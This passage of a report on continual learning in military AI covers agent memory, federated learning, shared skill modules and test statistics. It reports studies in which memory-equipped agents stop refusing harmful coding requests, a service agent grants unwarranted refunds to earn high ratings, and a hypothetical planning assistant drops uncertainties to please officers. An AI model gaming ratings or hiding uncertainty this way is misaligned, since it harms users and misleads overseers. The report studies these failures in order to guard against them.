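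The model also can't learn from its failures in the field or acquire an entirely new kind of skill. If it already knows how to carry a shield, it can learn to carry a heavier one, but a robot that repeatedly drops the shield needs a person to demonstrate a better grip. The design is therefore useful for handling gradual variation but much less useful for handling an opponent's new equipment.

Six of the ten authors, including the first five, work for Skylark Labs, and the physical tests used the company's dataset. The other four are at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley. The paper is unusually open about what was not measured, but a buyer should want someone with no stake in the product to repeat the tests.

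### Language-model agents that save notes and code

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act over many steps, for example by searching a database or running a program. The agent can save notes, procedures or code from one task and retrieve them for the next. A staff officer's planning assistant might save a note that a certain bridge can't carry tanks, and the note would then appear in the model's context whenever a route crosses that bridge.

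*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) tested agents that write general strategies instead of single facts. After each task, a language model judged from the record whether the agent had succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. The agent then wrote down what had worked or what to avoid, and the software retrieved the most relevant notes for later tasks. On a benchmark of website tasks, agents using three models started with success rates between 40.5% and 46.7%. Their rates rose by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points, and they needed fewer steps.

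Instructions written by people can help even more. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, gave agents folders of instructions, some with scripts and reference files, for 87 tasks in fields from cybersecurity to finance. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. When agents in three of these combinations instead wrote their own instructions first, their pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with no instructions. Sometimes the agents never opened what they had written, sometimes the writing took effort away from the task, and sometimes the instructions were wrong but confidently worded.

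This shows that a procedure written by a model may be convincing without being any good. It is not direct evidence against learning from experience, because these agents wrote their instructions before attempting the task, while Ouyang and colleagues' agents wrote theirs afterwards, with at least a rough judgment of what had worked.

Finding the right entry becomes harder as a library grows. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents with a collection of 34,000 skills. Performance fell when irrelevant skills appeared beside the useful ones, and fell further when the agents had to search for skills themselves. When the collection lacked the skills people had prepared for the tasks, the agents did little better than with no skills at all. In *SkillOS* (2026), training a separate model to manage the library raised success on simulated household tasks by 7.9 to 9.5 points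 over the same system with an untrained manager. The network doing the tasks stayed fixed, but continuing to train the manager in the field would bring back the problems of updating weights.

### When stored experience makes behaviour worse

The brain stores only some of what it encounters, and *Position* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, treats this selectiveness as the main lesson for AI. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how much selectiveness matters by giving three agents a small starting memory and comparing four rules for adding to it. The scores are the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

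| What enters the memory | Querying health records | Predicting a car's path | Detecting network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every result | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Results that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Results that match the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The agents did worse when they saved every new record than when they saved none, because they tended to copy whatever they retrieved. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent gave a similar answer, right or wrong, and a copied mistake could then enter the memory as a new record. Letting a language model choose what to save greatly helped the agent working with health records but made the driving agent do worse than it did with a fixed memory. Only the strictest rule clearly helped all three agents. That rule used known correct answers in place of human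 review, and a unit in the field usually doesn't have those answers.

Even accurate records can lead an agent to a wrong rule. Suppose a planning agent writes a rule after one quiet flight that a valley is free of enemy radar. It then routes later flights through the valley, and its records fill up with those flights. If an officer deletes the rule, the agent may read the records and write the same rule again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction.

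They propose keeping the records and discarding the rules. For each task, the agent either reads relevant records directly or derives temporary rules from them, which the software deletes afterwards. They compared this with a version that kept the rules, using two models on simulated household and shopping tasks. Discarding the rules raised success in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28.0 points, and the weaker model benefited most. Keeping the rules therefore did harm in these settings, but the experiment is weaker evidence about why, since Wang and colleagues found only associations between old and new faulty rules. The harm is not inevitable, since Ouyang and colleagues' agents gained from lasting notes.

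Memory can also make an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent repair ordinary software faults for three rounds and save its strategies, without changing its weights. They then asked it to write harmful programs, with those strategies in its context. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% before it had any memory to 54.4% afterwards, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

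In another test, Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that saved its actions and the customers' ratings. It behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. Safety declined gradually when the same researchers followed models that trained on their own data, but a stored experience can change behaviour much more abruptly. Passing a safety test in round 50 would therefore have been a poor guide to the agent's behaviour in round 60.

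A military assistant could learn a similar shortcut. If officers rate short, confident assessments more highly, an agent that saves those ratings may learn to leave out uncertainties. Shao and colleagues tested this kind of behaviour in 40 invented cases about sales, service, medicine and finance. Agents with memory took actions that had earned good ratings but harmed the user or the organisation in 71.8% of cases on average, compared with none for agents without memory. The researchers wrote most of the memories to bring out the problem, so the figure is not an estimate of how often it would happen in practice.

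Saved code creates a different risk, because a tool adequate for one job may be unsafe for another. Shao and colleagues gave eight models a harmless task followed by a similar but riskier one. In one example, the first task was to unpack an ordinary archive, and the second was to unpack one that might have been built to overwrite system files. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. Sometimes the saved tool was faulty, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

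A simple instruction to treat memories as references and decide independently helped only partly. It raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its initial level. Most of the models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones may resist better. But the mechanism isn't specific to any model, because an agent that makes good use of past experience can also act on experience that is misleading.

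### What a fixed network does and does not guarantee

None of these experiments involved a fielded military system. Singh and colleagues came closest, with a company trial that tested robots on missions such as sweeping for bombs with a metal detector. The argument for using this kind of memory in military systems therefore depends on how the memory works and on results from other settings.

The clearest advantage of storing skills in memory is easy rollback, as with SALON's terrain samples. Emptying the memory restores the system's original behaviour, and loading a saved copy returns the system to an earlier state.

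People can also inspect the entries, though some entries are easier to inspect than others. An officer can read a note about a bridge and check whether it is true. An engineer can replay a capsule's movement in a simulator but can't tell from its binary key which scenes will activate it.

Deleting a single bad entry is less reliable than emptying the store, because other entries may derive from the bad one. For example, a robot may store a false success and build three more entries on it, and the software may merge one of those with good entries. The system should therefore record which entries were in use whenever it creates a new one, and keep the originals after a merge. Wang and colleagues attach identifiers of this kind to their records for analysis. An engineer can use them to find and remove every entry that derives from a mistake.

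A capsule has a limited range, so a new way of gripping a bag should not affect how a robot crosses gravel. Notes given to a language model have no such limit, and the coding agent's strategies for repairing software also changed how it responded to harmful requests. A designer can restrict which notes the software retrieves for each task, but this doesn't control how the model uses the notes it sees.

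Entries can also interact. In one of Singh and colleagues' simulated tests, capsules that corrected mistakes added 6.9 points on their own and capsules that extended skills added 5.3, but the two kinds together added 16.1. Interactions could also be harmful, although this one helped. Checking each note separately would miss them, and an agent that retrieves five notes at a time from a store of 1,000 could retrieve more than eight trillion different sets, too many to test one by one.

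After a month in the field, two vehicles with identical networks may therefore behave differently in the same place. A maintenance record that lists only the network version would show them as the same system. The record also has to identify the contents of each vehicle's memory, or investigators won't be able to reproduce what either vehicle did.

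## Sharing learned skills between units

A vehicle that learns alone can learn only from its own surveys. Suppose a new type of mine turns up in one survey out of 200, and each vehicle makes two surveys a week. A single vehicle will take about 100 weeks, on average, to find one. A fleet of 20 makes 40 surveys a week, so it will find one in about five weeks on average. If the vehicle that finds the mine can pass on what it learned, the other 19 can recognise that type without having encountered it.

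The vehicle can send its data, the weights it has changed, or a compact module that holds one skill. Footage is the hardest to send because it is often too sensitive to move and too large for a weak link, according to Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*. The table compares the options over a 1 Mbit/s link.

| What the vehicle sends | Example size | Time to send | What an interceptor could learn | How people can check it |
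|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 10,000 sonar pictures, 2 GB | 4.4 hours | What the sensor saw, and often where | Look at the pictures and correct the labels |
| A network's weights | 22.9 million weights, 92 MB | 12 minutes | The trained network, and possibly traces of its data | Run the network on test pictures |
| A skill module | About 1 MB | 8 seconds | One skill, and possibly traces of its data | Test the module separately, or remove it |

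Sending weights takes longer than the table suggests, because units usually exchange them many times.

### Federated learning

Federated learning is the standard way to combine what several units have learned without collecting their data. Each round has four steps:

1. A central server sends the current weights, θ, to every unit it can reach.
2. Each unit k trains the network on its own n_k labelled examples and arrives at new weights, θ_k.
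3. The unit returns its new weights, or the change from θ, and keeps its data.
4. The server averages the results and uses them to start the next round:

θ_new = Σ (n_k/n) θ_k,

where n is the total number of examples held by the units that replied.

This average favours the units with the most examples. Suppose a network has a single weight, and its error is the squared distance from the best value for each seabed. One vehicle has 900 pictures of sand, where the best value is 0, and another has 100 pictures of rock, where it is 1. The average is 0.1, which gives an error of 0.01 on sand and 0.81 on rock. On rock, the unfamiliar ground, the shared model is much worse than the one the second vehicle had trained for itself. In its entry with SOFF, the Swedish defence industry association, the software company Scaleout warns that training on averaged central data erases local patterns, and offers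 to adapt the model to each site.

Averaging the units' weights can fail even when the units have learned the same task equally well. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and its task is to return the input unchanged. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both do this, but their average, (0, 0), turns every input into zero. Starting all units from the same weights each round and training them only briefly makes this failure less likely, because their weights have little time to move apart.

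When a unit loses contact, the average no longer includes its experience. Without the vehicle on rock, the shared weight in the example goes back to 0 and the error on rock rises to 1. The vehicles facing the heaviest jamming will probably lose contact most often, so the shared model will learn least about the places where the fighting is hardest. Scaleout's Andreas Hellander told TechRadar that training can continue with the units still reachable, and that units can switch to another server if theirs fails. This keeps training going but does not replace the missing experience.

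A returning unit can also damage the shared model with an out-of-date update. Suppose the vehicle on rock stored a change of +0.9 while it was out of contact, and other vehicles on rock have since moved the shared weight to 0.8. Adding the full change gives 1.7, which overshoots the best value of 1. The server can shrink old updates, discard them, or have the unit retrain from the current version.

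Researchers have also tried to do without the server, since losing it stops the process. In *Multi-Agent Distributed Lifelong Learning for Collective Knowledge Acquisition* (2018), Rostami, Kim and colleagues had each agent exchange knowledge with its neighbours. Their method assumed that all the agents learned in sync, which vehicles with unreliable links could not do.

### Sharing modules: the SKILL-102 experiment

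In 2021 DARPA began the Shared-Experience Lifelong Learning (ShELL) programme, which extended the ideas of L2M from one learner to many. Agents were to learn different tasks in different places and then exchange what they had learned.

Ge, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with DARPA funding in *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning*. They combined 102 public image collections, from flowers to aircraft, into a test called SKILL-102, with 5,033 classes and about two million training pictures. Every agent carries the same frozen vision network, which turns a picture into 2,048 numbers. For each task, an agent trains a small output layer that takes those numbers as input, and can also train offsets that slightly adjust the frozen network. It then broadcasts the layer and any offsets, along with a summary of the task's pictures. When another agent receives a new picture,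 it compares the picture with all its stored summaries and uses the layer and any offsets for the closest task.

The team tried two kinds of summary, one made of statistics and the other of five sample pictures per class. It compared the modules with eight existing methods in which a single agent learned all the tasks one after another.

| Method | Average accuracy after 102 tasks |
|---|---|
| Shared modules with offsets, sample pictures | 72.1% |
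| Shared modules with offsets, statistics | 70.6% |
| SUPSUP (a mask for each task over a random network) | 56.2% |
| Replay, ten pictures per class | 35.3% |
| EWC | 8.9% |
| Distillation | 8.4% |

The other four methods scored between 7.8% and 25.5%. Ge and colleagues gave the older methods each picture's task label if they required it, while their own agents had to infer it. But SUPSUP ran on a different network, which may partly explain its lower score. Replay did far worse here than in Zhu and colleagues' robot tests, which involved only five tasks.

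A module's accuracy does not change after training, so the system loses accuracy over time only by choosing the wrong module. Agents using statistical summaries chose the right task for every picture when they knew one task, and for 85% of pictures when they knew 102. They easily confused similar tasks, and assigned 11 of 18 test pictures from one cartoon series to another series. The same confusion could occur if two units each shared a module for similar armoured vehicles.

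The sample pictures added 1.5 points of accuracy but required sending much more data. The paper's text gives a figure of 1.81 megabytes per task, but one of its tables implies about 67, apparently because it counts the pictures uncompressed. By that table, in a group of 51 agents with two tasks each, every agent would receive about 6.7 gigabytes. This would take 15 hours at 1 megabit a second, compared with 14 minutes for the statistical version. Sending pictures also gives up much of the secrecy that makes modules attractive.

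Ge and colleagues calculate that the agents get more than 99% of the ideal speedup from working in parallel. They assume that every agent can reach every other and that sending a byte takes as long as 1,000 multiplications. A processor doing a trillion multiplications a second would finish eight million in the time a 1-megabit-per-second link takes to send one byte, so the speedup could be much smaller for agents communicating by military radio.

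One agent's modules can also help another agent learn a new task. With three training pictures per class, an agent learning to classify indoor scenes reached 52% accuracy starting from random weights and 71% starting from weights learned earlier for similar classes. The same method made no difference for household products, so the benefit depends on what the agents have already learned.

In 2024 Andrea Soltoggio and colleagues proposed a broader version of this idea in a perspective article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They described many separate units that learn throughout their lives on their own hardware and share knowledge through a common language. They left open what units should share and when. Ge and colleagues had avoided that question by having every agent broadcast everything it learned.

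### Sharing written experience and code

More recent work addresses that question for language-model agents, which can exchange text and programs even if their networks differ. *OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of three agents in Minecraft, each in its own copy of the same world. Each agent keeps private memories, such as where it built its camp, and shares its general lessons and programs.

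Every two game days, a language model merges the written lessons into a common store. It combines duplicates and notes when several agents have confirmed a claim. If two lessons conflict, it checks whether they are true under different conditions, such as one by day and the other at night. The programs enter the store unchanged because rewording code could break it. Each program is stored with its author's name and a count of its successes and failures, and only the author can revise or withdraw it.

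Over 30 game days, groups using each of four language models obtained obsidian, an advanced material. Giving one group's store to a new group with a different model improved the new group's survival. It is unclear how much of this came from sharing, because the main comparison was with agents that had no lasting memory or skill library, not with agents that had private ones.

*CoMIC* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) filters what agents share with each other. A central language model reviews each agent's record and rates its confidence in the review from 0 to 1. The software subtracts 0.1 if the record is short and another 0.1 if the review needed a second attempt. It admits records from weaker agents at 0.75 or above and those from stronger agents at 0.60 or above. Using the resulting advice, weak agents completed some tasks that an ordinary agent with memory always failed. But the model's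 confidence is a poor substitute for checking what happened, and the lower threshold makes it easier for a strong agent's mistake to spread to the other agents.

### Military trials

Most of the public evidence on federated learning in military systems comes from Scaleout and its partners. Researchers at Uppsala University founded the company, and NATO's innovation accelerator, DIANA, selected it in February 2025 for a drone reconnaissance project called FEDAIR, according to the university's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025).

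TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* describes the firm's design, in which drones and pilots' tablets run small recognition models and occasionally send selected updates to computers at platoon or company level. Those computers retrain the models on data from several sources and return new versions when a link is available. Hellander hopes to release several versions within a day, so that a model trained in a desert can adapt to a city. In the TechRadar interview, however, he says that people still label the selected pictures and that an operator must approve each new model, sometimes after it has run in parallel with the old one. These steps would limit how many versions a unit could safely release in a day.

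Oracle, which supplied hardware for the FEDAIR project, claims that the project demonstrated drones and ground units learning together, with local command centres combining updates while cut off from central command.

Scaleout has also published an account of a demonstration for the Swedish Air Force, which Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* summarises. One ground computer, at an air base, kept a stable link, while the company weakened and then cut the link to a second in an Uppsala laboratory. The second computer kept analysing video at full speed and selecting pictures for later training. When the link returned, it sent critical alerts first, then evidence that conditions had changed, and then model updates.

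If Scaleout's account is accurate, the software copes well with a lost link. The account does not show that sharing improved recognition, because the summary gives no accuracy figures from before and after an exchange. Scaleout says the software is already deployed under an active licence, but Tom's Hardware notes that the work has not yet led to a NATO procurement order or combat use. In a better-known demonstration with BAE Systems Bofors, a drone found and attacked a vehicle without any communication, which a fixed model could also do.

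### How one unit's error becomes every unit's error

Commanders often send several vehicles over the same ground so that one can catch what another missed. If each of five vehicles has a 20% chance of missing a certain mine, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But if they share a model that has learned to classify this mine as a rock, all five may miss it, and the extra vehicles add little protection.

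Ge and colleagues suggest that local authorities could learn to recognise people they have caught, including insurgents and spies, and share the results. If one office put the wrong person's photographs into its training set, every office would then look for an innocent person.

How an error spreads depends on what the units share. If 40 units average their weights equally, one unit's mistake changes the shared weights only a fortieth as much as it changed that unit's own weights. But if engineers find the mistake ten rounds later, they can't simply subtract it, because all the later training built on it. If the units share modules instead, a faulty module reaches every unit at full strength, but engineers can delete it by name.

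Sharing can also make a mistake look well supported. If one vehicle learns to label a shape harmless and a second vehicle uses the shared model to give a similar shape the same label, their agreement is not independent evidence. A store like Yuan and colleagues', which counts the agents that have confirmed a claim, should also record whether each agent had read the claim before confirming it.

Better distribution tools make the problem more urgent. Red Hat, a software company, describes an exercise called Heimdall in which a single operator could update the models on an entire fleet with no outside connection. The same tool would deliver a faulty model just as quickly. An opponent could plant the fault, or it could come from a labelling mistake.

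### When units learn apart

If units learn separately and share only when they can, their behaviour diverges. Ge and colleagues' agents end up identical, but only because each receives every module. In a fleet with unreliable links, each vehicle may hold any subset of ten new modules, which allows 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. If the vehicles instead train their weights on ten batches of data, the order of the batches also matters, and ten batches can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

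Every module added to a vehicle is another one it can choose by mistake, so testing each module separately is not enough. A vehicle that passed its tests with five modules could fail on a familiar object after receiving a sixth. Adapting the model to each site, as Scaleout offers, intentionally makes models differ across the fleet. This may be worthwhile for a sensor that never moves, but a vehicle that changes sites will need a different model, or at least another test.

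### Controls and their cost in speed

In *Networked AI*, Song, Jin and colleagues (2026) propose a supervisory layer that would limit the spread of errors among learning agents and keep the whole network stable. A military fleet can achieve much of this with staged release, in which a few vehicles receive an update first and the others receive it only after it has worked well on those few.

Staged release can delay an update for most vehicles by weeks. If the update causes a visible fault in one mission out of 50, the first group needs about 149 missions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Five vehicles would take 30 days at one mission a day each. If the old model loses a point of accuracy a week, it will lose more than four points while the other vehicles wait. Using 20 vehicles shortens the wait to eight days but exposes four times as many crews to a possible fault. The first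 group also has to work in varied conditions, since five vehicles on sand will not reveal a fault that appears only on rock. Staged release is least useful for catching missed targets, because crews may not notice them.

Keeping version records takes much less time. A fleet's records should show which modules each vehicle holds, where each module came from and who approved it, so that engineers can remove a faulty module from every vehicle that has it. Delays occur when two vehicles exchange modules directly while out of contact with their base. They can wait to use the modules until the base has recorded the exchange, or use them immediately and leave the records wrong for a while.

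A common reference model limits how far units can diverge. The frozen network in SKILL-102 serves this purpose. A fleet that shares weights can return all its vehicles to one approved version at regular intervals, but this erases any local learning not yet approved. A frozen network may also work poorly in new conditions. Ge and colleagues' offsets raised accuracy on dashboard-camera pictures by 32 points, but training with them took about 90 times as much computation across the whole test. If engineers replace the frozen network, they also have to retrain every module that depends on it.

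For target recognition, a staged release that takes weeks is acceptable, and a disconnected unit can keep running its last approved model. Scaleout says its units do this. Vehicles could share terrain samples like SALON's immediately, as long as each vehicle drives slowly over ground for which it has only another vehicle's samples.

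## Testing whether an update has improved the system and lost nothing

A team testing a learning system can examine either the updated model or the learning process. The updated model is the set of weights and stored skills that a unit is about to use. The learning process is the software, settings and data-selection rules that produced this model and will produce later ones. When a system learns during a mission, nobody can test the resulting model in advance, so the team has to rely mainly on tests of the learning process.

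A model can pass its tests even though the process that produced it is unreliable. A mine recogniser might do well after retraining on one survey but badly after retraining on the next, if the new pictures show only rock or an operator has mislabelled some of them. Training also involves chance, for example in the order of the pictures, so two runs on identical data can produce models with different faults. Some problems appear only after many updates, as they did with Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent.

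To test the update process, a team starts several copies of the system from the same state, gives each a different sequence of experiences and tests the resulting models. DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M) programme did this with its five simulated systems.

### The five L2M metrics

Baker and colleagues call each run of a system a lifetime. A lifetime alternates between learning blocks, in which the system practises one task, and evaluation blocks, in which evaluators freeze its weights and test it on every task. They then calculate five metrics, two of which compare the system with one trained on only a single task.

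| Metric | What it measures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | Later score on a task, minus the score just after the system last practised it | 0 |
| Forward transfer | Score on a task the system has not yet practised, after learning another task, divided by the score before | 1 |
| Backward transfer | Score on a task the system already knows, after learning another task, divided by the score before | 1 |
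| Relative performance | Total score while learning a task, divided by the single-task expert's total | 1 |
| Sample efficiency | How high the system's score rises and how quickly, compared with the single-task expert | 1 |

A value above the threshold counts as evidence of lifelong learning. For sample efficiency, the formula is

(S / S_expert) × (N_expert / N),

where S is the highest score the system reaches and N is the amount of practice it needs to get there.

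Suppose a recogniser scores 80 on sand, then learns rock, and its score on sand falls to 76. Its performance maintenance is −4 and its backward transfer is 76/80, or 0.95. If its score on rock rose from 20 to 30 while it was learning sand, its forward transfer is 30/20, or 1.5. If it averages 66 while learning rock and the expert averages 60, its relative performance is 66/60, or 1.1. If it peaks at 78 after 500 pictures and the expert peaks at 80 after 1,000, its sample efficiency is (78/80) × (1,000/500), or 1.95.

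Performance maintenance and backward transfer both measure forgetting, but they can give different impressions of a slow decline. If the recogniser loses one point on sand each time it learns one of ten further tasks, backward transfer is about 0.99 every time, which looks harmless. Performance maintenance compares every later score with the original 80 and averages −5.5. However, performance maintenance measures only change, so a system that never learned anything would score zero. Evaluators therefore need the other metrics as well.

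The evaluators used two main task orders. In the condensed order, the system practises each version of a task once, in a long block. In the dispersed order, it goes through them all three times, in blocks about a third as long and in a different sequence each time. The dispersed order is closer to field use, where a vehicle may cross sand, rock and sand again in one day. Baker and colleagues recommend at least 11 lifetimes for each test and expect that tests will often need more.

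### What the L2M tests found

These results date from 2023 or earlier and are useful now for showing what such a test can reveal. The University of Pennsylvania team compared two ways of learning to classify household objects, such as chairs and sofas, in a simulator. One used a factorised network, which combines parts that all tasks share with parts specific to each task. The other used meta-learning, which trains a system to learn new tasks quickly.

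| Metric | Factorised network | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | −0.44 | −20.81 |
| Forward transfer | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Backward transfer | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Relative performance | 1.94 | 2.38 |
| Sample efficiency | 1.61 | 3.40 |

Meta-learning was about twice as efficient and did better against the single-task expert, so a team that measured only learning would have chosen it. But it lost about 21 points on earlier tasks. That loss had a standard deviation of 15 points between lifetimes, so a single run could have made meta-learning look far better or worse than it was. The Pennsylvania team concentrated on the factorised network because it was more stable.

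HRL Laboratories, an American research company, trained a system to drive a simulated car and motorcycle, using a penalty on weight changes, similar to EWC, to protect old skills. In the dispersed order, performance maintenance rose from −2.73 to 0.26 when the team cut the penalty to a tenth of its strength. The team had predicted this, reasoning that short blocks leave tasks half learned and a strong penalty then preserves the half-learned skill. The improvement narrowly missed statistical significance, and sample efficiency fell by about half. The result is still a reason to test a protective method on the task order that the system will meet in use.

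Argonne National Laboratory ran one learning algorithm in two simulators and measured performance maintenance, the change in performance on old tasks after training on new ones. The average was −4 in the more complex simulator, indicating some forgetting, and +15 in the simpler one. A team that had used only the simpler simulator would have concluded that practice on new tasks improved old skills.

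Only 3 of the 18 configurations tested, which included earlier versions of some systems, scored reliably above zero for performance maintenance, while 13 scored reliably above the threshold for forward transfer. A system that kept every skill exactly as it was would score zero for maintenance and miss the threshold. But 13 of the 18 average maintenance scores were negative, so forgetting was common even in systems designed to avoid it. The paper gives two different totals for thresholds met across all five metrics, 52 of 90 and 45 of 85, both slightly more than half.

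Baker and colleagues also tried to measure whether systems recovered faster from a drop in performance as they gained experience. They counted how much practice a system needed to regain its earlier score after each drop, then fitted a line to these recovery times. The metric failed because some systems never regained the earlier score, and in others the scores fluctuated too much to show when recovery had happened. Fitting a line to these uncertain times made the errors worse.

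A unit would still want to know how long a system takes to regain a lost skill. A test team could set a pass mark for each skill in advance and count the lifetimes in which the system returns to that mark within a fixed amount of practice. A system that never recovers would then count as a failure instead of being left without a score.

### How many trials an update needs

Let p be the probability that an updated model fails one trial of a skill. If the trials are independent, the probability that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually take the 95% upper bound on p, which is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

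(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

To show that the failure rate for one skill is below 1%, the team needs about 300 trials without a failure, so ten skills require 3,000. If the next update could affect any of the ten skills, the team needs another 3,000 trials. With an update every four weeks, that is about 107 trials a day.

One failure in 300 trials raises the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and the team would need about 475 trials in total, with no further failure, to bring it back to 1%. Insisting on a perfect result would also reject many good models. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 trials on each of ten skills has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials per skill without a failure. A practical plan should therefore include more trials and allow a small number of failures, fixed before testing starts.

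The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred video frames of the same rock are closer to one trial than to 300. A team can run large tests of a recogniser on recorded pictures if it has enough different recordings with reliable labels. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a report for the US Department of the Air Force, describes test software from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. The software cut the time to evaluate a model from months to hours. But it measured the model's accuracy in isolation, so a team would still have to test the model within the complete system. A robot that handles explosives also needs physical trials, which are much slower.

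The same formula applies to the learning process if the team treats a whole lifetime as one trial. Eleven lifetimes may give a fair estimate of average forgetting, but if none ends in a serious collapse, the true rate of collapse could still be as high as 24%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the team would need about 300 lifetimes, each at least as long as the period for which the system will learn in the field.

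Repeated updates give mistakes more chances to get through. An update that raises one skill's failure rate to 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials. If a system receives 20 such harmful updates over its service life, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64%.

If one update in five is harmful, a system updated every four weeks will receive 20 harmful updates in about eight years, while a system updated daily will receive 20 in 100 days. Doubling the test to 600 trials per skill reduces each harmful update's chance of passing to about 0.25%, and the chance that at least one of the 20 passes to about 5%. The extra trials help only if the tests cover the skill that the update damaged.

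A team can also approve a slow decline even if it runs every test correctly. Suppose its rule lets each version score up to one point lower than the last, to allow for chance variation. After 20 updates, the system could score 20 points lower even though every version passed. The team should therefore compare each new version with a fixed, approved version as well as with the previous one.

### What an average score hides

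Suppose an old recogniser correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 test pictures and its replacement correctly classifies 910. The new model might have corrected 50 of the old one's mistakes and made 40 new ones. The scores of two equally good models would still differ by ten or more about a third of the time, so this is weak evidence of improvement. The 40 new mistakes matter more than the overall gain if, for example, most involve one type of mine.

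For every update, the team should list the cases that the old model got right and the new one got wrong. Engineers can then check whether these errors are concentrated in particular objects, seabeds, sensors or weather. Running both models on the same pictures also keeps differences in test difficulty from affecting the comparison.

A rare type of object needs its own test. If one type of mine appears in one picture in 1,000, a random set of 3,000 pictures will contain about three examples, and a model could miss all three and its score would barely change. The team needs about 300 varied examples to show a failure rate below 1%, so it has to collect them deliberately. It can lay dummy mines, search old recordings or generate pictures in a simulator. Simulated pictures may lack the marine growth or sensor faults that make real mines hard to recognise, so the team should first check that the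 model makes similar mistakes on real and simulated examples.

The most serious mistakes also need a separate passing standard. A team might accept a few more false alarms on rocks in exchange for finding more mines, but it should not let better recognition of tanks offset a new tendency to label ambulances as targets. One sensible rule is to halt the release after any new mistake of this kind until engineers have explained it. The tests for these mistakes must also include valid targets, because otherwise a model that rejected every target would pass.

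Testing alone becomes impractical for very low failure rates. Showing that a mistake happens less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If two networks that each fail once in 100 trials failed independently, they would both fail only once in 10,000, and each would need only 300 tests. But they may fail together, as vehicles with a shared model can. The chip company NVIDIA told the National Academies that it knew of no way to analyse such shared failures in driving systems. One of its designs instead pairs a network with rule-based software, and another component chooses between their answers. A military team could similarly use separate checks during operation to limit the effects of a model's mistakes.

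### What US test guidance requires

The Pentagon distinguishes developmental testing, which helps engineers find faults and check the design, from operational testing, in which representative users try the system in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs are hard to predict, can change with small changes in input, and depend on the training data in complicated ways. Frequent changes to a system make it even harder to generalise from any one test. The guidebook therefore treats testing as continuous and supports validating learning systems after units receive them. It leaves a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, to future editions.

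The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational testing. It requires a test plan to state when, how and how often models train, including any training during the tests. The plan must identify the regression tests, which check that a change has not damaged existing functions, and explain how changes in performance relate to earlier results. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that covers both familiar and unfamiliar conditions and that the developers never see. The programme manager must decide which events will trigger new testing after fielding.

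The manual also distinguishes a model from its learning process. It warns that repeated training on the same data can produce different models, and it allows but does not require testers to examine the learning algorithm as a separate component. Testers must describe any unexpected behaviour that appears as a system learns from its operating data.

Frequent updates make it harder to keep the test data secret. Every time testers report a score, developers learn something about the hidden set. After 50 updates, they may have adjusted the model to suit that set without seeing any of its pictures. According to the manual, the set will grow over time, which reduces this problem if the new examples also remain secret.

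The manual's biggest gap is that it concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI. Its procedures cover a recogniser that retrains on labelled sonar pictures, but not a robot that learns by trial and error or a planning assistant built on a language model, even though the last two may change in ways that are harder to test.

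The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023), another chapter of the Air Force report, notes that most AI models do not learn on their own in the field, and that retraining under operational conditions requires regression testing. The chapter on current testing adds that a retrained model should be evaluated under both the old and the newly observed conditions. For safety-critical or mission-critical systems, it recommends a small operational test before units receive any substantive update. Testers could use a realistic simulation to save time.

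The National Academies' report leaves open how much testing is enough, but it says the amount should depend on the size of the change and that later versions will usually need less. That is reasonable if the earlier results still apply. For example, when engineers add a separate module for one skill, they can reuse much of the evidence about the other skills and mainly test the new skill and whether the system chooses the right module. But when retraining changes all the weights, even a small update could affect any skill, so the team needs new evidence for each.

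The report also found that operational units had no staff, equipment or formal requirement to monitor, retrain or recertify models. Units away from base with poor communications links would probably need people who could retrain and retest a model on site. Even if a vehicle can train itself, somebody still has to check the result.

### Less capacity to oversee tests

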